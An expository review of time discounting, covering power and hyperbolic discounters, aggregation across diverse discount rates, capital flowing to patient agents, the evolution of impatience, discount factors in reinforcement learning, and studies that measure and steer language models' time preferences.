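A power discounter grows more patient with age without being rewritten, and it stays time-consistent because it planned to do so from the start. For example, an agent that weights utility at step t by 1/t² and can have either 10 units at one step or 15 units ten steps later will take the 10 if they arrive by step 44, and otherwise wait for the 15. It would have made the same choices if asked at step 1. A hyperbolic discounter also plans to be patient later, but when the time comes it is as impatient as before.

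The formula in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives an agent with these weights a horizon of 99 times its current age, if the agent ignores the last 1 per cent of the remaining weight. An exponential discounter may stop exploring its environment too soon, because the rewards from what it learns would come too late to matter to it. Lattimore and Hutter point out that a growing horizon can help with this problem.

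How impatient the agent is depends on its clock. If someone reset the clock at step 100, the agent would become as impatient as it was at step 1 and would abandon many of its plans.

### Serving people with different discount rates

An agent that serves several people may change its mind even if each of them is time-consistent. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows the difficulty with a single agent that has two objectives. Each day it can play, which yields 0.5 units discounted at δ = 0.5, or work, which yields 0.3 units discounted at δ = 0.9. Adding the two discounted sums gives these values:

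| Plan | Combined value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play for one day and then work. But if the agent recalculates the two sums the next day, it faces the same table and plays again. It ends up always playing, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that no reward function that depends only on the current state and action solves this problem in general. The proof assumes that the combined agent maximises expected utility, is time-consistent, and is indifferent between two options whenever everyone it serves is indifferent. It also assumes that the method must work for any set of individual preferences, and that each individual's preferences can make a difference.

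An earlier theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that the agent's value for any plan must be a weighted sum of the values each individual assigns to it, plus a constant. Suppose the agent serves Alice and Bob, and Alice is indifferent between two plans while Bob is not. Only Bob's preference affects the agent's choice, so the agent has to discount at Bob's rate. For other pairs of plans, Bob is indifferent and Alice is not, so the agent has to discount at Alice's rate. It can do both only if the two rates are equal.

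The agent can avoid this result by keeping track of time or of its past actions and continuing to use its first-day weights. On the second day, play is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and work 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the agent works as planned. But the weight of the impatient objective relative to the patient one drops to about 0.3 per cent after ten days. An agent that serves several people this way gradually begins to act almost entirely for the most patient of them. Pitis also describes a rule that is fairer to later generations but is not time-consistent.

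The same thing happens when people agree about everything except the discount rate. A group that gives equal weight to a person with δ = 0.5 and a person with δ = 0.9 discounts utility by 30 per cent for the first step of delay, but by only about 10 per cent for the eleventh, because by then the impatient person's weights are close to zero. *Decreasing Impatience* (2021) relates this pattern to work by Martin Weitzman and by Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv. A group of exponential discounters can therefore reverse its decisions, as a hyperbolic discounter does.

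### How capital moves to the most patient

Even if no agent changes its discount rate, the more patient agents may come to control most of the resources. Ramsey suggested in 1928 that households that differ in patience would end up divided between the thrifty, who have all they want, and the rest, who live at subsistence level. Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980. In the long-run steady state of his model, the most patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages.

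Under the Ramsey rule, if two households have η = 1.5 and discount rates of 2 and 5 per cent, the patient one's consumption grows two percentage points a year faster, whatever the return on capital. After a century, its consumption has risen about sevenfold relative to the other's. As capital builds up, its return falls towards the most patient household's discount rate. That return is too low for the other households to keep saving, so they spend what they own.

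The result assumes that households last forever, or pass on their patience unchanged, and that nobody taxes or seizes their capital. It also assumes that they can't borrow against future wages. If they could, impatient households would spend their future wages too, and their consumption would shrink towards zero.

Patience isn't enough if an agent's beliefs are wrong. Levine, Modica and colleagues (2011), in *Evolving to the Impatience Trap*, cite a 1992 paper by Lawrence Blume and David Easley for the finding that markets can favour the patient over the well informed. In 2006, Blume and Easley worked out how the two qualities trade off when traders can bet on every outcome and total resources neither vanish nor grow without limit. In the long run, the trader with the highest value of

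ln δ − (penalty for inaccurate beliefs)

ends up with nearly everything. The penalty is the relative entropy, a measure of how far a trader's probabilities are from the true ones.

For example, two traders bet on a fair coin. The first has δ = 0.98 and knows that the coin is fair, which gives a score of −0.020. The second has δ = 0.99 but thinks that heads has a probability of 55 per cent. The second trader scores −0.015 and wins in the long run despite being wrong. If the second trader thought the probability was 60 per cent, the score would be −0.030 and the less patient trader would win.

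### Evolution and impatience

Biologists have a different reason to expect discounting. A later birth counts for less in evolution because the parent may die first and because the child will make up a smaller share of a growing population. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, therefore set the discount rate equal to the sum of the death rate and the population's growth rate. If a population grows by 2 per cent a year and 8 per cent of its young die each year, a young animal should put off reproducing as long as another year of growing would raise its expected number of offspring by more than about 10 per cent.

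The risk of death accounts for only part of the observed impatience. Tannira and Bettencourt report that mortality alone predicts discount rates a tenth to a hundredth of those measured in people and animals. Some of the gap may not be time preference, since a slowly growing reward leads to the same choice as a high discount rate. Levine and colleagues add that a risk of death doesn't explain why impatience itself would evolve, because a perfectly patient animal would also hurry if it might die soon.

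One proposal is that impatience can protect against threats. In this model, farmers invest in a crop, and sheriffs invest in the means to punish farmers who refuse to pay them. The punishment comes after a delay, so an impatient farmer fears it less and a sheriff demands less. An impatient farmer also invests too little and grows a smaller crop. But children inherit their parents' patience, and sheriffs can infer it from how the parents behaved, so the children of impatient farmers face lower demands.

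In one version of the model, a farmer with δ = 0.5 produces 0.06 units less, net of investment, than a farmer with δ = 1. A sheriff demands 0.72 units from the patient farmer and 0.18 from the impatient one, so impatient families do better if the chance of meeting a sheriff is above about 12 per cent. Sheriffs evolve towards perfect patience, because patient sheriffs invest more in punishment and collect more. Society would be better off with patient farmers and impatient sheriffs.

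The advantage of impatience depends on the delay before punishment. If sheriffs could punish a refusal at once, a farmer's δ would not affect what the sheriffs could demand. The model shows that selection can favour impatience, but not that people became impatient this way.

Robin Hanson predicted that selection will eventually favour agents that take a long view. The wealth models support this prediction where property is secure and agents can pass on both their wealth and their patience. Human families pass these on badly, since children differ from their parents and often divide an inheritance. A long-lived fund, or software that copies itself exactly, could do much better. The prediction is weaker where others can seize what a patient agent saves, or exploit its concern for the future by threatening it.

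### Training with a discount factor

Developers also use a discount factor when they train artificial agents by trial and error. Tannira and Bettencourt note that developers mostly choose it for computational convenience. This δ is part of the training method, and the trained agent doesn't necessarily end up with the same time preference.

For example, if every training task gives a single reward at step ten, discounting multiplies the value of every policy by the same factor, δ¹⁰. Training with δ = 0.5 then favours the same behaviour as training with δ = 0.99, and neither determines how the agent would choose between an early reward and a late one.

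Training on immediate rewards alone can also produce far-sighted behaviour. Suppose people rate a language model's financial advice as soon as they read it. Nothing after the rating affects the training, so its δ could be zero. But if the raters prefer advice to save for retirement, the model will learn to recommend a plan that takes thirty years to pay off.

### What language models choose

Researchers usually measure a language model's time preferences by asking it to choose between money now and more money later. Early results suggested that models were very impatient. In *LLM economicus?* (2024), every model tested discounted later money more steeply than people do. The study covered sums of up to $1,000 and delays from one month to fifty years.

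In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) offered models $1,000 now or a larger sum one to sixty months later, and measured how large the later sum had to be at each delay. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's answers closely, and an exponential one fitted them poorly. The hyperbolic fit was better for larger models. The shape of the curve doesn't establish their conclusion that larger models give considerable weight to the future. A hyperbolic discounter with κ = 0.5 per month gives money sixty months away a weight of 0.03, while an exponential discounter with δ = 0.99 per month gives it 0.55. The main analysis also left out models with inconsistent answers, so it can't show how common a stable time preference is.

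Later comparisons found models to be more patient than people. In *Artificial Finance*, Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok (2025) asked seven models what later sum would be as good as $100 today, and compared the answers with a survey of 53 countries. The models' median answers were $105 in one year and $259 in ten. The medians for the whole sample, which was mostly countries, were $200 and $1,000.

Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok report that four models had a δ above 1, meaning they valued later utility more than earlier utility, and treat this as a departure from rational choice. The models' published answers don't support a δ above 1. No model asked for more than $110 in one year or less than $150 in ten, which by the paper's formula puts δ at 0.97 or lower for every model. The median answers correspond to interest rates of about 5 and 10 per cent a year, which an agent that maximises total utility might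 also ask for if it could invest the money.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, also found that models discounted several times less steeply than people. At the typical human rate they cite, $100 in a hundred days is worth about $43 now, while at the models' rates it is worth more than $67. But this patience wasn't stable, since prompting for step-by-step reasoning made a small version of Qwen3 more impatient and a larger version more patient.

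Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether 30 models could account for a deadline. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, and some prompts said that only results within one to five years mattered. The small Qwen3 model still chose the ten-year option about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. The leading commercial models chose correctly 95 to 100 per cent of the time, although some of the smaller ones relied on a simple rule that failed with longer deadlines.

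Other studies found similar instability. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models, including several built for reasoning, did not become steadily more willing to wait as the reward for waiting rose or the delay shrank. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that two reasoning models chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future, and proposed measuring how far a model's choices shift between prompts that favour the future and those that favour the present.

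*EconEvals* (2025) partly addresses this problem by pairing each measure of patience with two checks. One tests whether the model can solve a similar task with a single clear objective, and the other tests whether its choices are consistent enough to count as a preference. A model that fails either check may look patient or impatient only because it calculates badly or answers at random.

All these tests concern money, often as advice to a user, and the model neither receives the money nor waits for it. A model that recommends waiting may be applying an interest rate or repeating common financial advice, so the tests can't show whether it would give up something it valued in a long task of its own.

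Researchers can also change a model's answers without retraining it. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a fixed pattern to the small Qwen3 model's internal activity, which multiplied the odds of it favouring a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. The reverse pattern made it favour short-term answers. Stronger versions made its writing worse. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026), a pattern derived from general short-term and long-term answers also changed the model's advice about taking money now or later, although none of the text used to derive it came from that task. Whoever controls such a model can therefore make it more or less patient, whatever preference it had after training.
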